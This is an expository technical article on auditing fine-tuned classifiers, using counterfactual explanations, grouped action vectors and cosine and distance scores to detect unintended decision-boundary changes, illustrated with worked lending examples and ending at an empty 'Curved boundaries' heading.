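# Detecting Unintended Decision-Boundary Changes After Fine-Tuning With Counterfactual Explanations

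## Counterfactual explanations and changes in a fine-tuned model's decision boundary

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would change a machine-learning model's decision. A lender can use one to tell a rejected applicant what would have secured the loan. An auditor can also use counterfactual explanations to compare two versions of a model, by computing one for the same input before and after an update. If the two explanations differ, the model's decision boundary has probably moved near that input, which can happen without any loss of accuracy.

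Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, use the example of a bank to motivate the comparison. The bank's loan system, perhaps a deep neural network, is too complicated to inspect from outside. It rejects an application because of low income and a poor repayment record, as the bank's internal guidelines require. After the bank fine-tunes the system on new data, the system accepts the same application, although the guidelines have not changed. This exposes the bank to a risk that its guidelines rule out, so it would want to discard the update if it noticed the change.

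An unintended change to the decision boundary is hard to notice. A bank with a complete written policy could check every decision against it, but Artelt and colleagues remark in a footnote that such a bank would have little need for a system that learns a policy from data. They conclude that a person has to approve the change and needs a way to see what the update did.

When an update changes the decision on an application, running both versions on it reveals the change. Artelt and colleagues worry more about cases where the decisions agree. An update typically aims to keep the new model as similar as possible to the old one while handling the new data correctly, so the two may agree on every case in a test set. Their decisions can still depend on different features. Suppose that both versions reject a 28-year-old applicant with a modest income. The old version would have accepted her at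 a higher income, while the new one would accept her at the same income if she were 40. Accuracy is unchanged and a case-by-case comparison of outputs shows no difference, even though the bank now applies an age rule that nobody asked for.

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one decision to another. With two features, such as income and debt, the boundary can be drawn as a line on a chart that separates accepted applicants from rejected ones, but with hundreds of features it is a surface that can't be drawn. Retraining means fitting a model again, usually on newer data and sometimes from scratch. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on further data, starting from its existing parameters. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to change which requests a model refuses or how it handles harmful content, and the relevant boundary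 separates the requests a language model answers from those it refuses. The reference model, h, is the model before the update, and h′ is the updated model.

Models are routinely updated, sometimes while people are still acting on the advice they were given. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) notes that a lender may retrain its model, add new observations or alter the training procedure during that time. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a bank that advises an applicant to increase her savings, then slightly retrains its model before she has done so. The retraining shifts the decision boundary, and her improved application is rejected. Both papers look for advice that remains valid after the model changes. For someone auditing an update, however, advice that stops working is useful because it can show that the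 decision boundary has moved.

### How a boundary can move while accuracy stays put

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that test accuracy can fail to reveal that a decision boundary has moved. They froze pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn a text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. On top of each encoder they trained a simple linear classifier several times, changing only the random starting point. They then moved each test embedding towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius and number of steps, and counted how often the predicted label changed.

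For film reviews encoded with BERT, an older language model, the retrained classifiers had the same accuracy to two decimal places, while the share of reviews whose label flipped varied by 33 percentage points. For one encoder pair applied to film posters and plot summaries, the share of flipped labels varied by 59 points and accuracy by only 2. But in one chest X-ray setting the share varied by only 6 points, and in another accuracy itself varied by 14 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the difference anyway.

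A flip rate within a fixed radius mainly reflects the distance to the boundary, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the direction of the required change also altered. Gemou and colleagues also worked in embedding space, where a successful flip need not correspond to any review a person could write. A different random start was enough to move the boundary without anyone intending it, so a moved boundary alone does not prove that an update went wrong.

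Other work also supports the claim that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, with 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets. It ranked the input features for each model using SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among them. In 35.4% of cases, the two models' rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In the paper's example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the first rating is attributed mainly to prior convictions and the second mainly to age.

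Thackshanaramana, however, finds the disagreement mostly between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear models, whereas models of the same kind agree strongly. A fine-tuned model is nearly always the same kind as its predecessor, so 35.4% should not be read as the rate at which fine-tuning changes a model's reasons. The study shows that equal predictions do not guarantee equal explanations, but it does not establish how often an update changes a model's explanations while leaving its predictions the same.

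*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, includes a demonstration that comes closer to an actual update. It splits the Adult Income dataset, a standard set of census records, into two halves and trains a small decision tree on each. The second tree represents the model after new data arrive. The demonstration then explains both trees' decisions about the same person. Some of the conditions that would have changed the first tree's decision no longer fully hold for the second. This is a single simulated case, useful mainly because only the model changes.

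### The counterfactual explanation and its action vector

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced counterfactual explanations of automated decisions with the example of a loan application. The applicant learns that the bank refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer if her income had been £45,000. The general form is that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. This describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without making any claim about the model's internal workings. Such an explanation can therefore be given for a network with millions of parameters, and compared with the corresponding explanation for a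 second, equally opaque network.

Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, put the idea in a form suited to comparison. Let x be an input, written as a list of numbers with one number per feature. The counterfactual explanation is then

c = the smallest change for which h(x + c) ≠ h(x),

where "smallest" refers to some chosen measure of distance between x and x + c. The list c is the action vector, and it too has one number per feature. In the example of Wachter and colleagues it holds +£15,000 in the place for income and zero everywhere else. The direction of c, the counterfactual direction, shows which features have to change, which way, and in what proportion. Its length shows how far the input is from the boundary, provided that the search really did find the smallest change.

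Three properties matter when judging a counterfactual. Validity means that x + c receives the other decision. Proximity means that x + c is close to x. Plausibility means that x + c resembles inputs that actually occur, so it falls where the data are dense.

Validity, proximity and plausibility can conflict. Search methods commonly minimise a penalty for failing to flip the decision plus a weight times the distance from the original input, and the weight determines how much proximity to give up for validity. Plausibility often requires an even larger change. Artelt and colleagues point out that the closest counterfactual is very often an adversarial example, a slight perturbation that flips the decision but means little to a human reader. Wachter and colleagues also treat the smallest change as an ideal that one may have good reason to depart from, for instance when it involves something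 the applicant cannot alter.

Comparing explanations between models is also difficult because an input can have several smallest changes that flip its prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which changing the second feature flips the prediction, changing the third also flips it, and no closer change does. Its formal closest-world explanation therefore includes both changes, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one. If a search program returns the second-feature change for h and the third-feature change for h′, the two action vectors are perpendicular even if the boundary has not moved. Artelt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the explanation is unique, either because the type of model guarantees it or because the algorithm breaks ties by a rule. Without that assumption, a difference between two vectors may be due only to the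 search.

### From one vector per input to one per group

A bank with 10,000 past applications would get 10,000 action vectors from h and another 10,000 from h′. That is too many for an auditor to read, and averaging them may hide the changes the auditor is looking for, since one kind of applicant may now need more income while another needs less.

A group counterfactual is a single action vector shared by a group of similar inputs. Stępka and Stefanowski replace the N vectors for N inputs with k vectors for k groups, where k is much smaller than N. Their algorithm groups inputs that are close together and need similar changes. Each shared vector should be short and flip the decision for as many group members as possible. Validity, which is yes or no for a single input, becomes the proportion of group members whose decision flips.

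With eight groups, the auditor has sixteen vectors, eight from each model, and each describes a change that would flip the decision for a recognisable kind of case. For example, applicants with short employment histories and small loans might have needed more income under the old model but need a longer employment history under the new one. Grouping also helps the auditor locate where a boundary moved, because each group occupies a known region of the data. It reduces computation too, because the search for the point where a new input's decision flips can be limited to its group's direction.

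However, a shared vector will usually fail for some members of the group, and a change that affects only a handful of applicants in a large group may barely alter the vector. An auditor concerned about rare cases would have to go back to individual explanations or use more, smaller groups.

### Two scores for comparing action vectors

Let c be an action vector under h, for one input or one group, and c′ the corresponding vector under h′. Artelt and colleagues propose two ways of comparing them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

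cos(c, c′) = (c · c′) / (‖c‖ ‖c′‖)

Here c · c′ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖c‖ is the length of c. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between them:

d(c, c′) = ‖c − c′‖ = √[(c₁ − c′₁)² + (c₂ − c′₂)² + …]

A hypothetical model has two features, income and savings, both in thousands of pounds. The old action vector for some group is (15, 0), which means £15,000 more in income and no change in savings. The rows below give four vectors that an updated model might produce.

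| New action vector | What the group now needs | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 0) | the same as before | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | more income than before | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 15) | savings instead of income | 0 | about 21.2 |
| (−15, 0) | a lower income | −1 | 30 |

Artelt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the cosine ignores length, because they are more interested in updates that change which features matter than in those that require slightly more of the same change. The cosine also has a fixed range, so its values can be compared across distant parts of the data, which they do not think is possible with raw distances. However, ignoring length can hide a relevant change. In the second row, the bank now demands another £5,000, and the cosine does not reflect this. The two scores are best reported together, though both also have limits that depend on how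 the features are scaled.

### Intended and unintended change

Neither score distinguishes intended changes in the decision boundary from unintended ones. That distinction depends on the update's stated purpose. A change is intended if the purpose requires or permits it, and unintended otherwise.

Whether a change was intended depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning, which cannot be determined from h and h′ alone. Two banks could hold identical copies of both models but have fine-tuned for different reasons. One wanted to lend more readily to people with short credit histories, while the other wanted only to add last year's data under unchanged guidelines. The action vectors, cosines and distances would be the same at both banks, but the easier terms for people with short histories would be intended only at the first.

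Whether a change counts as unintended therefore depends on how the purpose of the update is worded. If a bank says only that the update should "reflect recent data", it permits almost any movement of the boundary that the data support. If it adds that the lending guidelines still apply, the change affecting the applicant whom Artelt and colleagues describe is clearly not permitted. Most real statements of purpose probably fall between these two, and they will not cover most of the boundary. Under the definition used here, movement in the regions they leave out counts as unintended, though much of it may be harmless.

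The same holds for a language model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one to refuse requests for help with making explosives, and it also begins to refuse farmers' questions about storing fertiliser. The decision boundary has moved in both places, and counterfactual explanations might well detect both changes, but we can tell that the fertiliser refusals are unintended only from the developer's account of what the training was for.

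## How group counterfactuals are compared before and after an update

Stępka and Stefanowski designed their procedure to explain concept drift, a change over time in the data a model handles. When a detector finds drift, the operator adapts the model to recent data and then wants to know what the adaptation changed. An auditor of a fine-tuned model can use most of the same steps. She computes a counterfactual for every input under h and merges the inputs into k groups that each share one action vector, then repeats both steps under h′. Finally, she pairs each old group with a new one and compares their vectors.

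### Merging inputs into groups

The grouping algorithm is a modified form of GLANCE, which Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GLANCE*. In the modified form, every input starts as a group of one with its own action vector. At each step the algorithm merges the two closest groups, where the distance between groups i and j is

M(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + [1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)].

Here xᵢ is the centroid of group i (the average of its inputs), and cᵢ is its action vector. The first term is the Euclidean distance between the centroids. The second term is 0 if the two action vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The merged group's centroid and action vector are averages of those of the two original groups, weighted by the number of inputs in each. Merging stops when k groups remain.

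Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose income is at least 0.45 or whose savings are at least 0.40, with both rescaled from 0 to 1. It has rejected three applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Action vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.15, 0) |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.05, 0) |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | (0, 0.10) |

The inputs B and C are equally far from A. But A and B both need more income, so the algorithm puts the distance between them at 0.10. The distance between A and C is 1.10 because their vectors are perpendicular. The algorithm therefore merges A and B first, which gives a centroid of (0.35, 0.20) and a shared vector of (0.10, 0). If k is 1, C joins them and the shared vector becomes roughly (0.067, 0.033).

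That last vector adds a little income and a little savings, which would get only B accepted. An averaged vector can therefore fail for most of its group and can point in a direction that no member needs. An auditor should report each group's validity next to its vector.

The formula also depends on how the features are scaled. If income is in pounds, a difference of a few hundred pounds between two applicants outweighs the direction term, which never exceeds 2. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the distance between two inputs can still reach about 1.4 with two features and 10 with a hundred. With many features, the groups may depend mostly on how similar the inputs are and only slightly on which changes they need.

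### What the original GLANCE does differently

Kavouras and colleagues instead wanted a short list of actions that would get as many rejected people as possible accepted with little effort. The peer-reviewed version, *GLANCE* by Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), first divides the rejected people into many small clusters with a standard method such as k-means, which assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre. It then generates several different actions for each centre. It merges clusters according to the sum of the distance between their centres and the distance between their average actions, and each merged cluster keeps the candidate actions of both. Finally, it returns the candidate for each cluster that flips the decision for the most members.

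If A, B and C each start as a cluster with the single action in the table, this version returns (0.15, 0), because that increase in income gets all three accepted. The modified version returns (0.067, 0.033) for the same people and model. Two auditors who both say they used GLANCE could therefore report different directions, so a comparison between h and h′ is meaningful only if both sets of groups come from the same version.

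Selecting an action is clearly better than averaging for advising applicants, but the choice is less obvious for detecting a moved boundary. An average includes every member's counterfactual, so if a third of a group starts to need savings instead of income, the shared vector turns partway toward savings. A selected action might not change at all. It might also switch abruptly if two candidates had changed the decision for almost equal numbers of people and a slight retraining reversed their order. However, a selected action usually works for more of the group, so its direction is easier to interpret.

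The original version also takes less computation. It needs counterfactuals only for the cluster centroids, whereas the modified version needs one for every input and begins by comparing every pair, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs.

Kavouras and colleagues tested their algorithm on five datasets with three types of model, allowing four actions each time. On average, the four actions together flipped between 95% and 100% of the rejected cases, but each person could use whichever action worked at the lowest cost. The figures therefore don't measure the validity of each group's vector for its own members, which an auditor needs. They also don't apply to the version of the algorithm that averages.

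### Choosing k, the classes and the search method

The user has to set the number of groups. Stępka and Stefanowski estimate it beforehand with x-means, an extension of k-means that also estimates the number of clusters. This assumes that the data form separate subgroups, each gathered around its own average. Stępka and Stefanowski acknowledge that x-means works less well on uniform or diffuse data, and that GLANCE may then divide the inputs poorly. A bank's applicants may well be spread out like this, with no natural gap between modest and middling incomes.

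The modified version of GLANCE also runs separately for each predicted class. In preliminary experiments, groups on opposite sides of the decision boundary sometimes merged when both were close to it. A merged group would make little sense because some of its members need to be accepted and others rejected. The original GLANCE avoids this problem because it considers only people who received the unfavourable decision. A drift analysis covers both classes, so the modified version produces k groups for each.

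The third modification changes how individual counterfactuals are found. Stępka and Stefanowski first tried the method of Wachter and colleagues, which trades validity against proximity. They found that a different random seed could greatly change the counterfactuals and therefore the final groups. They replaced it with FACE, which also optimises for plausibility. They argue that plausible counterfactuals are more stable, and that their drift explanations would be unreliable without this stability. They give no figures for the improvement.

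Wachter's method is described as the original choice in GLANCE, but Kavouras and colleagues report in the extended version of their paper that their main results used DiCE, a program that generates several varied counterfactuals. In the setting they chose, DiCE changes randomly selected features and tests whether the decision flips. GLANCE accepts any search method, so the auditor has to choose one and keep it fixed.

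FACE's counterfactuals depend on data density as well as on the decision boundary, so new data could alter them even if h and h′ were identical. Stępka and Stefanowski compute the old groups from data before the drift and the new groups from data after it, which suits their purpose. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of fine-tuning should use the same inputs for both models and the same reference data for FACE.

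### Matching the groups and comparing their vectors

Running the algorithm on both models gives the auditor two unordered lists of groups. Stępka and Stefanowski pair the groups one to one by the Euclidean distance between their centroids, so the old model's group of young applicants with small loans is matched with the most similar group from the new model. They prefer this rule because it fits how people judge similarity. It also leaves the action vectors out of the matching, since pairing the groups with the most similar vectors would make the update look smaller than it was.

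A group without a counterpart is reported as having appeared or disappeared. For each matched pair, the user calculates the cosine similarity of the two action vectors, then compares them feature by feature. Artelt and colleagues use the absolute difference for each feature, which shows how much each requirement changed but not whether it rose or fell. If a group's vector for income and savings changes from (15, 0) to (0, 15), the absolute differences are both 15. The signed differences, −15 and +15, show that savings have replaced income.

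Matching by centroid does not fully solve the problem, because the groups depend on the action vectors. If C in the example above needs a different action under h′, C may join another group. Both groups' centroids then move, although no applicant's data have changed, and part of the difference between the matched vectors comes from the change in membership. A small update could therefore rearrange the groups substantially if two possible merges were almost equally good. One check is to keep the groups found under h and average the new action vectors over the same members. If the large difference persists, regrouping did not cause it.

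Stępka and Stefanowski set no numerical threshold for a worrying difference. They say only that stable vectors suggest a minor change and that significant differences suggest a larger one. A cosine of 0.8 might be worrying for one model and ordinary for another, depending on how much the vectors vary when nobody intends a change. They also set no maximum distance for matching two centroids.

### Checking the data and the model's outputs

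Stępka and Stefanowski call the action vectors the explanation layer of their analysis. They add a data layer and a model layer because a changed vector could have several causes.

The data layer compares the average value of each feature before and after the drift, separately for each class. For a lender, this might show that the average income of applicants labelled as bad risks has risen. Averages are easy to compute and read, but they can miss changes where two subgroups move in opposite directions. If both models receive the same labelled inputs, the averages are identical and give no information about the update. An auditor could instead compare the fine-tuning data with the original training data, which might suggest why a boundary moved.

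Drift researchers distinguish between two kinds of change in the data. Virtual drift changes which inputs occur but not the correct label for any given input. Real drift changes the correct label for a given input, such as when a type of applicant who used to repay begins to default. Stępka and Stefanowski define real drift in this standard sense when they review earlier work, but they reverse the two names when they describe the data layer.

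The model layer measures prediction disagreement, the average absolute difference between the two models' outputs over n inputs:

D(h, h′) = (1/n) Σ |h(x) − h′(x)|

If the outputs are 0 for rejection and 1 for acceptance, D is the proportion of inputs on which the decisions differ. If the outputs are probabilities, D also includes changes in confidence, so an applicant whose probability of acceptance rises from 0.51 to 0.95 adds 0.44 to the sum even though both models accept her. Stępka and Stefanowski calculate D over the old and new data together.

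The comparison also measures disagreement between the original and updated models locally, near each group's centroid, because a serious change in a small group barely affects the overall figure. If the update reverses every decision in a group of 40 among 1,000 applicants and changes nothing else, overall disagreement is 0.04 but disagreement within the group is 1.

High local disagreement means that decisions changed in a region, and the action vectors can then show which features now matter there. If disagreement is low but the vectors have changed direction, as in one of Stępka and Stefanowski's simulations, only the counterfactuals reveal the change. Such a change is hard to verify because an unstable search method would produce the same pattern.

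### Groups fixed in advance

An auditor can avoid matching groups by defining them before computing any counterfactuals. A lender could use age bands, and a language model developer could use types of request, such as questions about medicines or computer security. Each group then has the same members under h and h′, so a change in membership cannot cause a difference between the group's two average vectors.

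*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of this kind to generate counterfactuals that treat people fairly. A protected attribute such as gender, recorded as 0 or 1, determines each person's group. The paper contrasts its method with FACTS, an earlier fairness audit that finds subgroups by searching the data for combinations of feature values. Such subgroups would also suit a before-and-after comparison if the auditor found them once and used the same ones for both models.

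In the extended version of GLANCE, Kavouras and colleagues offer another compromise, an algorithm called T-GLANCE that divides people with a decision tree and assigns one action to each branch. The user chooses which features the tree may split on, so the groups have readable descriptions such as "under 30 with no savings". But the algorithm chooses among those features by testing how well the resulting actions work on the model, so it could grow different trees for h and h′. To compare the models, the auditor would need to grow the tree once and apply it to both.

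People in a fixed group, such as an age band, may need quite different changes, and the group's average vector may then describe none of those changes. Kavouras and colleagues similarly say that clustering by features alone tends to produce actions that either are too demanding or work for too few people. Fixed groups also reveal only changes that follow the divisions the auditor chose. Age bands would probably miss a new rule that affects applicants in one postcode, while learned groups might reveal it if enough of those applicants needed the same change.

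When an auditor has a specific concern, such as whether an update has made age affect the model's decisions, fixed groups seem better because the result does not depend on a clustering algorithm. Learned groups are more useful for finding changes nobody anticipated. An auditor could use them to find a suspicious region, describe it in plain terms, and then test that description as a fixed group on new inputs.

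### Sharing a direction instead of a vector

A group can also share only the direction of change, with each member moving as far as it needs to. *GLOBE-CE* (2023), by Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, uses this approach to explain a model's behaviour beyond single inputs. In the example above, "more income" works as a direction for all three applicants, with A and C moving 0.15 and B moving 0.05.

Kavouras and colleagues object that this leaves people with too many different actions, one for each step length. In an example using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, GLOBE-CE produced 67 actions by default, and its results were much worse when they limited it to three. They also point out that people given only a direction do not know how far to go.

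These objections are strong if the purpose is to advise people, but they matter less for comparing models. Cosine similarity uses only directions, which GLOBE-CE provides without averaging vectors of different lengths. The step lengths separately show whether people have to move further under h′ than under h, and an auditor does not need to turn them into a short list of recommendations.

A more relevant problem is that one direction may not suit a whole population. In the extended GLANCE paper, Kavouras and colleagues ran GLOBE-CE without a limit on the number of actions on a dataset of home-equity credit applications. With a tree-based model, GLOBE-CE flipped only about 30% of the rejected cases. A comparison based on that direction would reveal little about the other 70%. GLOBE-CE also has a variant with several directions, and an auditor could fit a separate direction for each fixed group.

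### Choosing individual inputs to inspect

To find rare cases that a group's vector doesn't show, an auditor can use Artelt and colleagues' interest function, i(x, h, h′), which scores each input by how differently the two models treat it. The auditor can rank existing inputs by score or search for new inputs that score highly. Artelt and colleagues require the score to be non-negative, to vary continuously with the models, and to be higher for more interesting inputs. The score should be 0 where the models coincide, and it should be 0 everywhere only if the models are identical or differ only in that their two labels are swapped.

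An obvious candidate is the difference between an input's two counterfactual explanations. To turn cosine similarity into a non-negative score, Artelt and colleagues use

i(x, h, h′) = 2 − cos(CF(x, h), CF(x, h′)),

where CF(x, h) is the counterfactual input that the search finds for x under h. If the two explanations are identical, the cosine is 1 and so is the score, although their own requirement is 0. Using 1 − cos instead corrects this without changing the ranking.

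As written, the formula also compares the counterfactual inputs rather than the changes that lead to them. Suppose an applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000, or (30, 10) in thousands of pounds. The old model would accept her at (45, 10) and the new one at (30, 25). The changes, or action vectors, are (15, 0) and (0, 15), which are perpendicular. But the cosine between the two counterfactual inputs is about 0.89, because both consist mostly of the income and savings she already has. The score is therefore 1.11, close to the value for no change, whereas comparing the action vectors would give 2.

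Artelt and colleagues use the action vectors in a revised formula and add a small constant to the cosine's denominator. The constant keeps the score continuous near a decision boundary, where an action vector shrinks to zero and its direction becomes undefined. For inputs on the boundary, the cosine term becomes 0, so they score 2, the same as inputs whose explanations are perpendicular and higher than inputs whose explanations have not changed. This contradicts the paper's claim that the revised formula marks boundary inputs as uninteresting. An auditor who ranks by this score should first remove inputs that lie almost on either model's boundary.

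Searching for counterfactuals under two models can be slow, particularly when the auditor is also searching for the inputs with the highest scores. Artelt and colleagues therefore offer an approximation for models whose decision is the sign of a differentiable score f(x), with h(x) equal to 1 or −1. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how quickly the score rises as each feature increases. Moving against the current decision along the gradient gives

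CF(x, h) ≈ x − η h(x) ∇f(x),

where η is a positive step size. The action vector is the part after x, and since cosine similarity ignores length, η has no effect on the comparison. If both models make the same decision about x, the auditor needs only the angle between their gradients at x.

For a linear model, the gradient gives the exact direction to the closest point on the boundary. For other models, Artelt and colleagues rely on the score being smooth enough, and a deep network's boundary may face a different direction where a straight line from x meets it. The method also requires access to gradients, so an outside auditor who can only submit applications cannot use it. It seems best suited to shortlisting inputs for which the auditor can then compute full counterfactuals. But among 10,000 inputs, the highest scores will probably look large after almost any retraining, so the auditor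 can use a shortlist to decide where to look but not to judge how much a typical applicant's explanation has changed.

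## What cosine and distance scores measure: mathematical results and worked cases

For linear models, a cosine of 0.8 between the old and new action vectors means the boundary has turned by about 37 degrees. Artelt and colleagues prove this exact relationship in one theorem and bound the distance between the two counterfactuals in another. A fine-tuned neural network meets the conditions of these theorems only approximately, and even in a linear model some changes barely affect one score or the other. The worked cases use invented numbers and only two features so that readers can check them by hand.

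### The cosine theorem

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total:

h(x) = sign(w · x).

The weight vector w holds one weight per feature. Artelt and colleagues assume that w has length 1. They can assume this without excluding any classifier, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no decision. The boundary is the set of points where w · x = 0. With two features, it is a line through the origin, perpendicular to w.

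To reach the boundary from x, we need a change c for which w · (x + c) = 0, so w · c must equal −w · x. Because w has length 1, the size of w · c is at most ‖c‖, and it equals ‖c‖ only if c is parallel to w. The shortest change is therefore parallel to w:

c = −(w · x) w.

This change takes x exactly to the boundary, and the slightest further step flips the decision. The updated model has its own weight vector w′, also of length 1, so its action vector is c′ = −(w′ · x) w′. Putting both into the formula for the cosine gives

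cos(c, c′) = (w · x)(w′ · x)(w · w′) / (|w · x| |w′ · x|) = h(x) h′(x) cos(w, w′).

The first theorem is that if both models give x the same label, h(x) h′(x) is 1 and the cosine between the action vectors equals the cosine between the weight vectors.

Suppose an update changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). At x = (2, 3) the old total is 2 and the new one is 3.4, so the models agree. The action vectors are (−2, 0) and (−2.72, −2.04), and the cosine between them is 0.8, the same as between the weight vectors. Every other input on which the models agree also gives 0.8. The theorem helps an auditor who can't read the weights, because one closest counterfactual from each model is enough to find the angle between the boundaries.

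If the models disagree about x, the cosine changes sign. At x = (1, −2), the old total is 1 and the new one is −0.4. The action vectors are (−1, 0) and (0.32, 0.24), with a cosine of −0.8. The boundary has turned by the same 37 degrees as before, but this input is now on the other side of it, so the new action vector points in nearly the opposite direction from the old one. The score of −0.8 therefore does not mean that the model has almost reversed its use of the features.

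Artelt and colleagues state the theorem for any data point, but their proof uses the action vector as the weight vector, which drops the sign. Their definition of a model difference supplies the missing condition because it covers only inputs that both models label correctly. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) use a similar rule to keep advice to applicants up to date as a model changes. They retire a counterfactual once the model already gives the original input the desired decision. An auditor should likewise leave out of the cosine calculation any input whose label has changed, and count it as a prediction disagreement.

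In the extreme case, an update reverses every decision. Then w′ = −w, the two minus signs cancel, and c′ is identical to c. The cosine is 1 and the distance is 0, although the bank now rejects everyone it used to accept. Prediction disagreement is 1, so it detects the change.

### The distance theorem

The second theorem limits the distance between the two counterfactuals:

‖c − c′‖ ≤ √8 · ‖x‖ · √(1 − cos(w, w′)).

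Artelt and colleagues state it for the counterfactual inputs x + c and x + c′, but x cancels when we subtract one from the other. Using the formulas for c and c′, and then subtracting and adding (w · x) w′, we get

c − c′ = (w′ · x) w′ − (w · x) w = ((w′ − w) · x) w′ + (w · x)(w′ − w).

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and w and w′ have length 1. Each of the two terms on the right therefore has length at most ‖w′ − w‖ ‖x‖, and their sum has length at most 2 ‖x‖ ‖w′ − w‖. Since ‖w′ − w‖² = 2 − 2 cos(w, w′), substituting gives the theorem. The proof does not use the labels, so the bound also applies to inputs on which the models disagree.

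In the example with x = (2, 3), the distance between (−2, 0) and (−2.72, −2.04) is about 2.16. The length of x is √13, or about 3.61, and the theorem gives a limit of about 4.56, more than twice the actual distance.

A geometric argument gives a tighter limit on the distance between the two counterfactuals. With two features, each counterfactual is the point where a perpendicular from x meets a line through the origin. Both points therefore lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to x. If the two lines meet at an angle θ, the distance between the points is ‖x‖ sin θ, which here is 3.61 × 0.6, or 2.16. With more features, the distance is at most ‖x‖ sin θ. The theorem's limit is always at least twice as large.

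An auditor usually knows the distance and wants to use the result to learn about the angle. For boundaries through the origin, sin θ is at least the distance divided by ‖x‖, so a large distance proves that the boundary has turned. A small distance proves much less, because an input near the origin has a small distance however far the boundary turns.

The cancellation of x also requires both models to explain the same input. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) keep the model fixed and change the input slightly by adding random noise with a variance of 1 to each of d features. For a linear model, they find that the expected squared distance between the two counterfactual inputs is d − 1, which is 99 with a hundred features. The expected squared distance between the two action vectors is only 1, whatever the number of features. Comparing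 action vectors therefore removes most of this noise when the old and new groups contain different people.

### Boundaries that do not pass through the origin

Most classifiers have an offset, a number b that the weighted total has to reach. The boundary is then w · x = b, and the action vector becomes (b − w · x) w. This vector is still parallel to w, so the cosine theorem holds, but the distance theorem no longer does.

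For example, a lender might assess applicants on income (x₁) and savings (x₂), both in units of £10,000. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and savings of £30,000 is at x = (2, 3). The old model accepts anyone with an income of at least £50,000, so its boundary is x₁ = 5 and the action vector is (3, 0). One update could raise the required income to £70,000, which shifts the boundary without turning it. Another could change the boundary to 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 5, so that savings count too.

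| New boundary | New action vector | Its length | Cosine with (3, 0) | Distance from (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 7 | (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 5 | (1.28, 0.96) | 1.6 | 0.8 | about 1.97 |

The cosine ignores length, so it does not detect the first update. Applying the distance theorem without its condition would wrongly imply that the distance must be zero when the cosine is 1. The distance alone would show an auditor that both updates changed something, but its values, 2 and 1.97, are almost the same even though the changes are quite different. The applicant is worse off after the first update and better off after the second, when the applicant needs £12,800 more income and £9,600 more savings instead of the original £30,000 more income.

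The two distances are so similar because distance combines a change of length with a change of direction:

‖c − c′‖² = (‖c‖ − ‖c′‖)² + 2 ‖c‖ ‖c′‖ (1 − cos(c, c′)).

For the shift, the first term is 4 and the second is 0. For the rotation, the terms are 1.96 and 1.92, so about half of the squared distance comes from the boundary being closer to the applicant and half from the change of direction. Reporting the two lengths along with the cosine would separate these effects.

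The distance score also depends on where the applicant is. The old and rotated boundaries cross at about (5, 1.67), and the circle argument works again if we measure x from there instead of from the origin. The applicant is 3.28 units from the crossing point, so the distance score is 3.28 × 0.6 = 1.97. Someone at (4.7, 1.67), with an income of £47,000, is only 0.3 units from it. Her distance score is 0.18, about a tenth of the first applicant's, but her cosine is still 0.8. Ranking groups by distance score could therefore put a group near the crossing point last even though its decision rule changed just as much.

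Research on changing data often uses a rotating decision boundary as a test case. Kostrzewa and colleagues use the Rotating Hyperplane, a standard artificial data stream in which the boundary turns gradually. In their two-feature illustration, a counterfactual that worked at the start had stopped working by the time the model had processed 1,700 more samples.

Testing whether an old counterfactual still works takes little compute and gives different information from the cosine and distance scores. In the lending example, the old counterfactual, (5, 3), fails after the shift because an income of £50,000 is no longer enough, but it still works after the rotation, where its total is 5.8. The test would therefore detect the stricter income rule but miss the new role of savings.

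Cosine similarity also changes little under a small rotation. Suppose a lender that used only income starts to give age one-fifth of the weight of income. The cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.98. Because a high cosine does not exclude a small dependence on a forbidden feature, an auditor has to check the entry for age in the action vectors if the lender's guidelines rule out using age.

### Curved boundaries

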